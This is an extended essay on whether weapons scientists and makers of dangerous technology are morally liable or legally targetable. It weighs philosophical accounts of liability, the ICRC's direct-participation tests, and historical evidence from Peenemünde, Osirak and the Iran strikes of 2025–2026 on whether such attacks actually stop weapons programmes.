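McMahan has replied that killing most civilians would be disproportionate because they bear so little responsibility, and that it would rarely achieve anything. He also thinks that nearly all soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are somewhat at fault. Lazar answers that many of these soldiers have good excuses, so a standard that spares the civilians should spare those soldiers too.

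Deciding how responsible the makers of a dangerous technology must be to lose their protection from harm is hardest below the top of the organisation. A chief weapons designer may contribute more than any individual soldier, so she might lose protection even under a fairly high threshold. A low threshold would expose technicians, cooks, customers and the teachers who trained them, but a high one might protect nearly all of the 200 specialists. Attackers who can identify individual makers have less excuse for treating them all alike than an army on a battlefield does.

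In *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019), the philosopher John Forge argues that designing weapons is wrong because it creates means of harming people. He does not think a present need for defence can justify it, because a design can outlast the war or government it was made for, and its designer cannot control who uses it later.

Even if Forge is right that scientists should refuse this work, it doesn't follow that anyone may kill those who accept it. Many wrongful acts, such as fraud, do not make a person liable to be killed. Killing a designer is also less useful because designs outlast their designers, a point central to Forge's own argument.

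### Five defences

A weapons designer can say that someone else decides whether to use the weapon. McMahan imagines an official whose dishonest legal arguments allow a government to introduce torture. An innocent suspect cannot stop her torturer, but she can prevent the torture by harming the official. McMahan thinks the official is liable to be harmed because his arguments helped to bring about what the torturer does. A murderer's mother is not liable, even if she knew there was a tiny chance her child would kill, because having a child does not cause his later crimes in the right way.

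Lazar's example falls between these two. A gunsmith legally sells a weapon to a man who, unknown to her, plans to attack his former boss. On McMahan's account she bears slight responsibility, because selling weapons is a risky activity. Lazar finds it hard to believe that this permits the boss to kill her if he needs her body as a shield. A designer who knows who will use her weapon, and for what, resembles the official, while one who sells to many lawful buyers is closer to the gunsmith. Garren points out that political leaders have more control than scientists over how a country uses a weapon. That may be a reason to act against the leaders first, but the scientists can still share responsibility. The defence is of little use to the makers of the invented devices, which can fail without anybody deciding to cause harm.

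The defence that *the work has good uses* is stronger, but McMahan gives it limited weight. Many people would hesitate to call an ambulance driver liable if her vehicle went out of control. McMahan sees no clear line between her and someone driving a sick dog to the vet, or a philosopher driving to a seminar, and concludes that all of them are liable. Bazargan would protect the ambulance driver because everyone has reason to accept the small risk in return for emergency care. He would not protect ordinary drivers, since public transport could provide much the same benefits with less harm. The invented devices also do badly by this test, because they benefit their owners while endangering everybody. They would do better if they supplied clean water and nothing safer could.

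On McMahan's account, a weapon's maker is not liable if building it is actually justified. He describes a bomber pilot in a just war whose attack on a military target will also kill civilians in a neutral country. The attack is justified, so the pilot is not liable, but McMahan thinks the civilians may still shoot him down to save themselves, and that outsiders may not intervene on either side. A scientist working on a justified deterrent might be in the same position. People whom her work would wrong could have a right to resist her, but that would not give a third country a right to kill her.

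A maker may also say that she *honestly doubted the danger*. Reasonable doubt is a complete defence on a culpability account, but on McMahan's it usually only reduces her responsibility. He thinks a person has no responsibility for a harm if the act that caused it wasn't known to be risky, as when a man presses a button on his phone, which a villain has secretly connected to a bomb. A physicist who studied the principle behind the devices before anyone suspected a danger is in the same position. The 200 specialists are more like the conscientious driver, because they have heard the warnings and know that others think the work is risky, even if they reasonably disagree.

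Lazar gives reasons to be lenient about honest mistakes. Soldiers have to judge a war when experts dispute the moral principles and governments hide the facts, and they face propaganda from sources they usually trust. Weapons scientists may understand the technology better than anyone, but they can be as ignorant as soldiers about their leaders' plans.

If an attacker tries to kill a specialist because he reasonably but wrongly believes that she is about to cause a catastrophe, he is in the same position as the mistaken resident. On Otsuka's view, he would be the one liable, and she could kill him in self-defence.

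Having made only a tiny contribution is a good defence for someone who acts alone, but a much weaker one for someone who knowingly joins a harmful plan. Bazargan imagines 20 people who conspire to push a boulder off a cliff onto an innocent person, although fewer than 20 could move it. No one person's push is necessary, but each of them is fully responsible because they are working together to kill. If people instead act separately, and each adds a marginal amount to a harm that would happen anyway, he thinks each may be responsible only for her own contribution. Engineers who share a plan to build a weapon for a massacre resemble the conspirators. The makers of the devices also work together, but towards a harmless goal, so it is much less clear that each is responsible for every accident.

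The conspirators could also say that someone else would have done it, and they would be no less responsible. A hired killer is no less a murderer because someone else wanted the job. But killing a maker can still be pointless if someone else would take over the work.

How easily others can replace a scientist is a question of fact. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes the scientists killed in Iran in June 2025 as potential successors to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who died in an attack in November 2020. Many regard him as the architect of the country's nuclear programme. If others can replace a scientist, attackers might kill the likely successors too. But someone who might take the job next year has even less responsibility than the person doing it now.

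### A designer, an engineer, an investor and a cleaner

Suppose a lead designer, a junior engineer, an investor and a cleaner are connected with the company that owns the two factories. In one version, the company makes the useful devices already described. In the other, a government has secretly hired it to make weapons for a massacre.

If the lead designer knows about the massacre, she has almost no defence. She is helping to carry out the plan, the weapon has no good use, she has no honest doubt, and her contribution is large. She may be liable to be killed if that would prevent the massacre and nothing milder would. Killing her probably would not prevent it if a deputy has a copy of her design. In the peaceful version, she is responsible for a risk but intends no harm. A culpability account protects her if she has been careful. McMahan's account could make her liable if one of her devices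 were about to fail, but her link to the harm would depend on something she controls, such as a flaw she knew was possible.

The junior engineer may see only one component. If the company has told him that the weapons are medical equipment, and he has no reason to suspect otherwise, he is like the man with the phone. If he has guessed the truth and stays, he has joined the plan, and having a small part in it is a poor excuse. But he would probably be easier to replace than the designer, so killing him would be less likely to prevent anything. In the peaceful version, he has little responsibility, and attackers would need much stronger reasons to harm him than to take away his access to the factory.

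An investor's money may make the project possible, even though she doesn't design or build anything. If she knowingly pays for the massacre, she can be as responsible as the official who made torture legal. Someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund is more like a taxpayer, whose money supports many purposes, most of them harmless.

Bazargan's later paper on war profiteers suggests that an investor might be liable even if her money caused nothing. He argues that people who knowingly trade in large quantities of resources that armed groups have stolen from civilians have a duty to return what they gained. In extreme cases, a culpable refusal could make them liable to lethal force, but only if no other remedy exists and their failure to pay contributes to deaths. An investor in the devices has not taken stolen property, and a court could seize her profits without hurting her.

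The cleaner has the strongest defences in either version. She doesn't choose what the factory makes, she would do the same work in a school, and another cleaner could replace her tomorrow. If she has discovered the planned massacre and says nothing, she may have failed in a duty to warn people, and could be liable to some lesser harm if that harm would stop the plan. Otherwise, she would be liable only if the bar for responsibility were very low. Killing her in an attack on the building would need the same justification as killing a night watchman, even if the designer in the next room is fully liable.

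## What does the law of war say about weapons scientists?

Under the law of war, whether the lead designer of a weapon is a lawful target depends on whether she belongs to the armed forces and, if she doesn't, on what she does during the war. It doesn't depend on whether she is to blame for the harm the weapon will do. A conscript is therefore a lawful target even if he is blameless, but the civilian who designed his rifle usually isn't, even if she knew her government would use it for aggression.

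The main rule, Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, protects civilians from direct attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The Protocol is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but lawyers widely accept the rule as customary law, which binds every state. The American government accepts only part of the rule as customary.

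Scientists who serve in the armed forces don't have this protection. An enemy may attack them at any time, whatever their duties, unless they have surrendered, are captives or are too badly wounded to fight. A civilian employee can also become part of the armed forces without enlisting if the state gives her a continuing combat role, but working for the military isn't enough on its own.

Israel relies on both rules to defend its killing of Iranian scientists in June 2025. In *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026), the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs says some of them were military scientists serving in Iran's armed forces. If so, they were lawful targets whatever they were working on. The ministry says others worked on nuclear weapons for a research organisation within Iran's defence ministry, and classes them as taking a direct part in hostilities. Most of the legal argument is about this second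 group.

### Three tests for direct participation

No treaty defines direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, held expert meetings over five years to define it. The experts could not agree, and Schmitt, an American military lawyer who took part, recalls that many of them asked the organisers to remove their names from the resulting guidance. The ICRC published this non-binding guidance in 2009 as its own view.

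According to the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a civilian takes a direct part only if her act passes three tests.

The first is the threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. The harm doesn't need to have occurred. Schmitt argues in his Lieber Institute article that work on a nuclear weapon easily meets this threshold, because an enemy has to plan more cautiously once the other side has one, even if nobody uses it.

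The second test, direct causation, is met if the act directly causes the harm or is part of a coordinated military operation that does.

The third test, belligerent nexus, requires that the purpose of the act be to help one side in the conflict by harming the other. Research that merely turns out to be useful for a bomb does not pass. The test concerns the purpose of the operation, not the motives of each person in it, so a scientist whose government forces her to work on a weapon can still be a direct participant, even though on many moral accounts that pressure would be a strong excuse. But someone who does not know what her work is for keeps her protection, like the junior engineer whose company tells him he is making medical equipment.

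### Why research and production usually fail

Weapons scientists' work usually fails the test of direct causation. Under the ICRC's interpretation, an act must cause the harm "in one causal step", which excludes work that only builds up an army's capacity to do harm later. The ICRC counts scientific research and design, and the production and transport of weapons, as indirect participation unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation.

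A civilian takes a direct part in hostilities by driving ammunition to soldiers firing at the front or planting a roadside bomb, but not by driving ammunition from a factory to a port or assembling a bomb in a workshop. In a drone strike, the people who steer the aircraft, mark the target and transmit the orders all take a direct part because together they carry out one attack, but a scientist who designed the drone years earlier does not.

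The people who make an army's weapons and food don't become direct participants just because the army could not fight without them. A lookout at an ambush is a direct participant, even if he was one of several and the ambush would have succeeded without him. The ICRC's aim is to limit how many civilians an army may kill, rather than to identify who contributes most to a war, and it argues that looser standards would expose much of the population to attack.

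Schmitt reports that the experts with military experience rejected the ICRC's position on bomb assemblers. Improvised bombs were then causing more coalition casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq than any other weapon, and people often assembled them close to where others would soon use them. These experts considered assembly part of the coming attack. That reasoning is harder to apply to a nuclear programme, which may be months from producing a weapon and not tied to any particular operation.

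Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, and they regain it when they stop. The ICRC would not permanently remove protection from someone who participates repeatedly, because attackers can't reliably tell whether she will do so again. Schmitt and the other military experts, however, thought that a bomb assembler remained a lawful target away from the workshop.

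This matters for scientists because attackers may strike them at home. Qaiumzadeh (2025), in *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science*, reports that strikes on residential areas in June 2025 killed at least 14 scientists, engineers and members of their families. Even if designing a weapon counted as direct participation, a narrow reading of "for such time" would protect the designer while she slept.

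### An exception for exceptional experts?

According to a footnote in the ICRC guidance, experts at the ICRC's meetings generally regarded civilian weapons scientists as protected, but some doubted whether this could hold in extreme situations, where one person's expertise was "of very exceptional and potentially decisive value" to the outcome of a war. They gave the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

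Hays Parks, an American military lawyer who also attended, had gone further in *Air Law and the Law of War* (1990). He distinguished civilians who support the general "war effort", such as ordinary factory workers, from those who work directly on the "military effort". He put wartime scientists developing radar and rockets in the second group and thought them closer to combatants than to civilians. He also worried that if the law treated both groups alike, attacks aimed at the second group would kill ordinary civilians.

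In a 1989 legal memorandum for the US Army, Parks suggested as a rule of thumb that someone may be a lawful target if his country exempts him from military service because his civilian job is worth more to the war. Parks had senior weapons scientists in mind, but governments have exempted miners and farm workers for much the same reason. His rule therefore also needs a test of how closely the work is connected to fighting.

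In 2004 Schmitt proposed a test for direct participation in hostilities, which asks whether a person performs an indispensable function in making it possible to use force against the enemy. For nuclear scientists, he would consider how advanced the programme is, how important the individual's work is to it, whether she knows what the work is for, and whether the country could deliver a finished weapon. In doubtful cases he favours finding direct participation. He argues that this protects civilians overall, because it encourages them to keep away from military work and stops soldiers from losing respect for the law.

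The ICRC would instead presume, in cases of doubt, that a person is protected. This seems safer when the doubt is about facts, such as whether a physicist works on reactors or warheads. A mistaken attack kills someone the law protects, and an incentive to avoid weapons work doesn't help a physicist who never did any.

Schmitt assumed for the sake of analysis that the scientists killed in June 2025 were important to developing a nuclear weapon rapidly. He leaned towards thinking the attacks were lawful, but said he did not have enough facts to decide.

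Nicholas Tsagourias, an international lawyer, is more confident. In Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), he argues that the scientists' expertise was hard to replace and gave them a critical and direct link to Iran's nuclear capability. The Israeli foreign ministry similarly says that they had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and used it to try to achieve a pivotal effect on the conflict. This reasoning closely resembles the ICRC's footnote, but the footnote records a doubt some experts had. According to the guidance itself, an indispensable contribution can still be indirect. A lawyer who relies on replaceability therefore has to reject the ICRC's test of causation, not just apply it to an unusual case.

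In *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, thinks it is unlawful to attack civilians working on a weapon if they are not taking a direct part in hostilities. He quotes the record of a 2006 meeting at which several experts insisted that nuclear weapons experts had not counted as direct participants since the Second World War, however valuable their work. He also doubts that any one scientist today matters as much as Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

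Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann go further in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), calling deliberate attacks on the scientists a war crime and the American position a minority view. Their claim of an "overwhelming consensus" of academic experts against that position is probably too strong, because their evidence is the ICRC's expert process, where Schmitt remembers fair support for the idea that some weapons are different.

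Qaiumzadeh voices scientists' fear of becoming targets because of what they know. He says those killed in 2025 worked in fields such as materials science, aerospace engineering and laser physics, and asks what would stop rival countries from attacking geneticists or artificial intelligence researchers next. Schmitt would agree that expertise alone does not make someone a lawful target, since the person's work must be for a weapon. They disagree about whether people who knowingly build a weapon are lawful targets, and about how much evidence an attacker needs about each person.

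Even on the more permissive view, the attacks may have been unlawful if Iran was not building a bomb. In *Airstrikes on Iran*, the lawyer D'Alessandra told the International Bar Association that the scientists were lawful targets only if Iran was actively pursuing a nuclear weapon and their work was essential to producing it. Israel said its intelligence showed this. But *Israel's Illegal War on Iran*, by the campaign group CJPME, quotes the American director of national intelligence telling Congress that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon".

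Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to the law of targeting in the renewed war of 2026, repeats that involvement in general war production is too remote to count as direct participation in hostilities. It adds that an enemy may not attack civilian political leaders for what they have done or may do in future. If the same rule applies to civilian scientists, an attacker may not kill a retired designer or a student who might succeed her.

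### The person, the workplace and the war

Even when an army may not target a scientist, it may be allowed to bomb the laboratory where she works. The building must be a military objective, meaning it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Zwanenburg thinks a place where people are actually developing weapons could meet this test, as arms factories generally do. Israel lists laboratories, enrichment plants and archives of weapons knowledge among its targets.

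Dumont and Budelmann would presume that a research site is civilian, but they think Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent pointed to a military purpose, since power stations usually need 3 to 5 percent. Lawyers often call a site that serves both civilian and military purposes "dual-use". Peace Mark, in an article on the wars of 2025 and 2026, argues that the term describes what the site can do and has no legal effect of its own. The site's legal status depends instead on whether it really contributes to military action.

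A civilian scientist doesn't become a lawful target by entering such a building. Attackers must count her expected death when they judge whether civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to avoid killing her. If they could destroy the same equipment at night, they would have to justify bombing the laboratory when 50 people were at work. They also couldn't call the scientists' deaths incidental if the purpose of the attack was to kill them.

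The rules on targeting apply equally to a country defending itself and to the one that attacked it. A state may therefore lawfully kill enemy soldiers even if its war is illegal, and fighting a lawful war does not entitle it to attack protected civilians. In McMahan's theory, by contrast, a weapons maker's liability depends partly on whether the threat she contributes to is unjust.

Tsagourias thinks Israel acted in lawful self-defence in 2025 because it had a last opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack, but he still discusses the scientists under the law of targeting. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, called the war almost certainly illegal within hours of its start. Even if he is right, some of the people Israel killed may have been lawful targets. Similarly, Just Security's analysis of the 2026 strikes on Iran's leaders calls the war illegal but concludes that many of the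 leaders killed were lawful targets.

### Outside armed conflict

The rules on direct participation apply only during an armed conflict. At other times, human rights law forbids a state to take life arbitrarily, and its agents may kill only when strictly necessary to protect someone from a serious and immediate threat. A weapons scientist driving to work poses no such threat. Killing her is also murder under the criminal law of the country where she dies, even if a government approved it.

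These rules probably applied to the covert killings of Iranian scientists before 2025, which many people attribute to Israel. After the suspected assassination of an Iranian cyber-defence specialist, the philosopher Don Howard accepted that someone directly involved in developing weapons could be a target in war. But Iran was not then at war with any likely attacker. Howard feared that if other governments stayed silent, such killings would gradually become accepted, and Iran could then claim a right to kill American specialists in return. The European Union did object to the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, calling it a "criminal act", as HonestReporting noted.

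Treaties against terrorism may also apply. Opinio Juris' *Is Killing Iranian Nuclear Scientists Terrorism?* (2012) examines a convention on terrorist bombings that exempts certain acts by military forces. The article concludes that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, could not use the exemption because Mossad is a civilian agency. It also stresses that nobody had yet established that Mossad was responsible for the killings.

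A state can avoid these stricter rules if it shows that it was already at war. Israel says that it has been in an armed conflict with Iran for years, and the IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) repeats the claim for the attacks that began in February 2026. Lawyers often say that a conflict between states continues until renewed fighting is no longer reasonably likely. Zwanenburg doubts that the conflict continued until June 2025 on this basis, since the two countries had not exchanged fire for more than six months. He still thinks that the law of war covered Israel's attack that month from the first strike. If years of hostility and occasional attacks were enough to count as a continuing war, the peacetime rules would offer little protection to scientists in any country with a lasting enemy.

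The invented country is at peace, so killing its 200 specialists would be murder, even if their devices were as dangerous as the critics believe. If a foreign state went to war with the country, the specialists would still be civilians. Their work would not meet the test of belligerent nexus as long as they were building useful devices that might fail by accident, and not weapons to use against that state. Even Schmitt's approach would not then make them lawful targets.

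## Has attacking scientists or factories stopped a technology?

An attack on a weapons programme can hit only lawful targets and still be wrong if it leaves people in as much danger as before. Harm that doesn't avert the danger fails the necessity test, and on McMahan's account nobody is liable to a harm that prevents nothing. The moral argument therefore depends partly on what past attacks achieved. Killing a designer may pass the test if it ends the programme, but if her deputy finishes the design six months later, the attackers have to show that the delay justified killing her.

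A delay is sometimes very valuable, because a war may end, a government may fall or negotiators may reach an agreement in the meantime. But a government under attack can also use the time to build a larger programme and hide it better.

### Rockets and reactors, 1943 to 1981

On the night of 17 August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research station where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. They aimed at the scientists' housing as well as the workshops. The raid killed more than 700 people on the ground, but most were foreign labourers in a nearby camp, and very few were leading engineers. Historians often estimate that it delayed the V-2 by about two months. Germany moved production into tunnels, where thousands of concentration camp prisoners died, and began firing V-2s at London in September 1944. The delay probably saved hundreds of lives, but the raid killed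 many people who had no choice about being at Peenemünde.

In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg had orders to kill him if a German atomic bomb seemed close. Nothing in the lecture suggested that it was, and Berg left him alone. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, so killing Heisenberg would have prevented nothing. *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* (Tobey, 2012) attributes such plots to desperation, saying that governments consider them when they face an apparent threat to their existence and see no military or diplomatic alternative. As the Heisenberg case shows, a desperate government may also be wrong about the threat.

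In 1962 and 1963 Mossad ran a campaign against German specialists who were building rockets for Egypt. One man connected with the programme disappeared in Munich, and an attack on an Egyptian rocket factory killed five people. Most of the Germans left over the next few years, and Egypt never got its rockets to steer properly. Fear probably drove some of the specialists away, but West Germany, under pressure from Israel, also helped to find them jobs at home. It is hard to tell how much the violence added to the effect of the job offers.

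In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulon, damaging reactor parts that were about to go to Iraq. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. Some accounts report eleven deaths.

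### Did the Osirak raid work?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked for the US National Security Council, argued more carefully that the raid only delayed Iraq, but for just long enough. Saddam Hussein had no bomb when he fought the Gulf War in 1991, and afterwards sanctions and inspectors kept him from building one.

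Reiter doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb in that time. Estimates of its yearly plutonium output ranged from 1 kilogram (the Central Intelligence Agency) to 8 kilograms (Israel), and a bomb needs several. To make enough for one weapon, Iraqi staff would have needed to move heavy radioactive rods about 1,200 times in front of French technicians who were always on site. France could then have cut off the fuel. Roger Richter, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, thought Iraq could have evaded the checks, and Iraq did keep inspectors out for a few months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

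If Reiter is right, inspection would probably have worked as a milder alternative, and McMahan was wrong to see the raid as the last chance. But in 1981 Israel had some reason to doubt that France would be so firm.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer judges that a decade after the raid Iraq was on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons.

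It's less clear that the raid caused all of this. Reiter reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. The order doesn't show that a weapons programme had begun, but it suggests that Iraq might have started one without the raid, perhaps on a smaller scale and less secretly. Either way, the raid did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, and it took a major war and years of inspections to do so.

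### Iran since 2007

In their history of these attacks for Inkstick, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark count ten scientists from Iran's nuclear programme killed between 2007 and the Israeli attack of June 2025, and at least 14 killed in that attack. Other counts are higher. Dnevni avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, a Bosnian summary of a *Telegraph* story, gives more than 30.

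The first ten killings did not prevent Iran from making large nuclear advances. A 2015 agreement had limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran built up a stockpile enriched to 60 percent. That is not far below the level needed for a bomb, which is 90 percent according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

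Israel and the United States attacked both people and buildings in June 2025, and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Salem and Shalev (2026), in *Before winding down the war*, report that the first strikes of 2026 killed Jabal Amelian, chairman of SPND, a defence research organisation that Western governments have long accused of gathering the knowledge needed for a weapon. A later strike killed nine people, including SPND's head of research. An Israeli security source told the reporters that the targets included laboratories, libraries, archives, scientists and "the ranks that could replace them".

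These attacks destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The best evidence that force set the programme back comes from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, who said in October 2026 that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the sites, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

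But as of November 2026, inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With further processing, that could be enough for nine or ten bombs. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, but Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites. They also don't know exactly where at Isfahan the remaining enrichment plant is. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

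Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, found in August that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed Iran's nuclear programme but had not stopped it. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on the programme, told Salem and Shalev in April that Iran could in theory turn its material into a weapon within one to two years if the fighting stopped. Israeli officials are considering more strikes, according to Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment*, so they evidently don't think the programme has ended either.

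Bombed factories may recover faster than the nuclear sites have. Western intelligence agencies estimate that Iran is again making about 50 ballistic missiles a month, roughly half its prewar rate, according to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026).

Nobody can say how much danger the attacks averted, partly because American intelligence had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a weapon. Tobey had warned in 2012 that killing scientists could make a secret programme harder to monitor. Iran is responsible for its decision to shut the inspectors out. But a government that attacked while inspectors were working has a weak case for claiming that their absence leaves it no choice but to attack again.

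### Evidence from many attacks

The effect of a single campaign is hard to judge, because nobody can observe what the programme would have done without it. Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an enemy from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a weapon but is unlikely to destroy a programme, and may even make a government want the weapon more. Tobey also thinks assassinations might delay a programme but not halt it, while inviting retaliation and making a diplomatic solution less likely.

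Jordan and Whitlark's article gives no average length for the delay. Their cases also combine very different acts. When the Allies captured German scientists at the end of the Second World War, they gained the scientists' knowledge as well as denying it to others. Killing the scientists would only have denied it to others. The attacks on Iran since 2025 killed scientists and destroyed facilities at the same time, so it is almost impossible to separate the two effects.

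The evidence on attacks against facilities is more systematic. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) draws on a list of every known attack on nuclear facilities since 1941, and of cases in which a state seriously considered attacking but did not. It examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American planners did not know about some of Iraq's nuclear plants.

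The finding about peacetime attacks depends on very little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two, on Osirak and on a Syrian reactor in 2007, and scholars disagree about what the Osirak attack achieved. Both were also easy cases, because each country had concentrated its work in one place, and Iraq depended on France, which refused to help it rebuild. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran had spread out its facilities and had enough skilled people to replace them.

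They also noticed that the successful attacks came long before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is when international law gives them least support. Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. A country that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel will recover sooner. Its leaders also have more invested in the programme, and the attack gives them a new reason to want a deterrent. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

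Braut-Hegghammer thinks negotiation has worked better, and gives the example of an agreement that restrained North Korea from 1994 to 2000. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so the agreement also only delayed the bomb. But it did so without killing anyone, which matters a great deal under the necessity test.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The strongest evidence that scientists are harder to replace than laboratories comes from universities. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared two disasters in German and Austrian science. Between 1933 and 1940, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scientists, including about 15 percent of physicists and 19 percent of mathematicians. Between 1942 and 1945, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings.

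The comparison is useful because neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended much on how well a department was doing. The government dismissed most of these scientists for their ancestry, and bombs aimed at a city hit its university buildings more or less at random. In the 2012 version of the paper, Waldinger followed 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates from 1926 to 1980. He measured their output by counting papers in leading journals and expressed the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely departments differ.

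When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists to dismissal, or one person in an average department, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and had still not recovered in 1980. When it lost 10 percent of its buildings to bombing, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and recovered by 1961. Waldinger estimates that dismissals reduced the number of papers from affected departments by about a third between 1933 and 1980, while bombing reduced it by about 6 percent between 1944 and 1980.

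Losing one of the best 5 percent of scientists did far more damage, lowering long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Waldinger thinks this is because leading scientists attract other good ones, and departments that lost them hired weaker scientists for decades.

The gap between the two effects is clear in later years but less certain in the short run. In 1950, when Waldinger first observed departments after the bombing, there was about a 10 percent chance of finding a gap that large even if the two effects were equal.

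Early data from the war in Ukraine suggest the same pattern. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. Russian attacks had damaged 22 of the top 100 universities, but the loss of scientists and of international collaboration seemed to explain most of the decline.

There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to weapons programmes, or to take them as an argument for killing scientists instead of bombing their laboratories. A weapons laboratory has to make one thing work once, unlike a university department, which can go on publishing indefinitely on many subjects. The Nazi government was also driving out its own scientists, while a government whose scientists are under attack will usually try hard to replace them.

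Most of the scientists Germany dismissed emigrated, and some of them, including Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, later worked on the American atomic bomb. The dismissals therefore moved dangerous knowledge to other countries instead of eliminating it. Killing scientists prevents them from taking their expertise elsewhere, but it can make martyrs of them and provoke retaliation.

Losing buildings may also delay a modern nuclear programme much more than it delayed a university department in the 1930s. Mathematicians then needed little more than a library, and much of physics required only modest equipment, whereas enriching uranium takes large plants full of specialised machines. Iran had not repaired its enrichment sites by October 2026, which is consistent with this, though it may also have been waiting for the war to end.

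### How a programme can slow down and survive

Waldinger found that the loss of scientists does lasting damage to scientific output. This is consistent with the evidence that weapons programmes survive assassinations, because Jordan and Whitlark ask whether a programme ended, and work can slow down for years without stopping.

Suppose a weapon takes 200 specialists three years to develop, or 600 person-years of work. Attackers kill 20 of them at the start. If nobody replaces the dead, the other 180 finish about four months late. But if the government is alarmed and hires 60 more people after a year, and they are as good as the original staff, the weapon is ready three months earlier than it would have been without the attack. If the recruits are only half as productive, it is ready on the original date. The attack removes expertise in every case, but a determined government can compensate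 by hiring more people, as Saddam tried to do after Osirak.

A programme stops only if it loses something it can't replace or if its government gives up. One exceptional scientist might be irreplaceable, and Waldinger's results for the best 5 percent make that more believable. Attackers would still need to identify that person before the work succeeded and act before anyone else learned enough to continue it.

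Governments can reduce that risk by making their scientists easier to replace. Israeli experts say Iran gave every key scientist in its nuclear programme at least one deputy, according to Dnevni avaz. After June 2025 it also moved most of the surviving scientists to guarded houses and gave their university teaching to people with no link to the programme. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, says in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* that Iran will fill the vacant posts, but he thinks it will struggle to replace the dead scientists' experience.

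Lamson adds that successors may be too frightened to work on a weapon. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli military intelligence officer, thinks the killings have not weakened the surviving scientists' resolve to support the regime. Both are informed opinions, and it would be hard to test them by surveying scientists in hiding. Frightened experts may also take their knowledge elsewhere. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns that some Iranian scientists might sell what they know to other states or armed groups.

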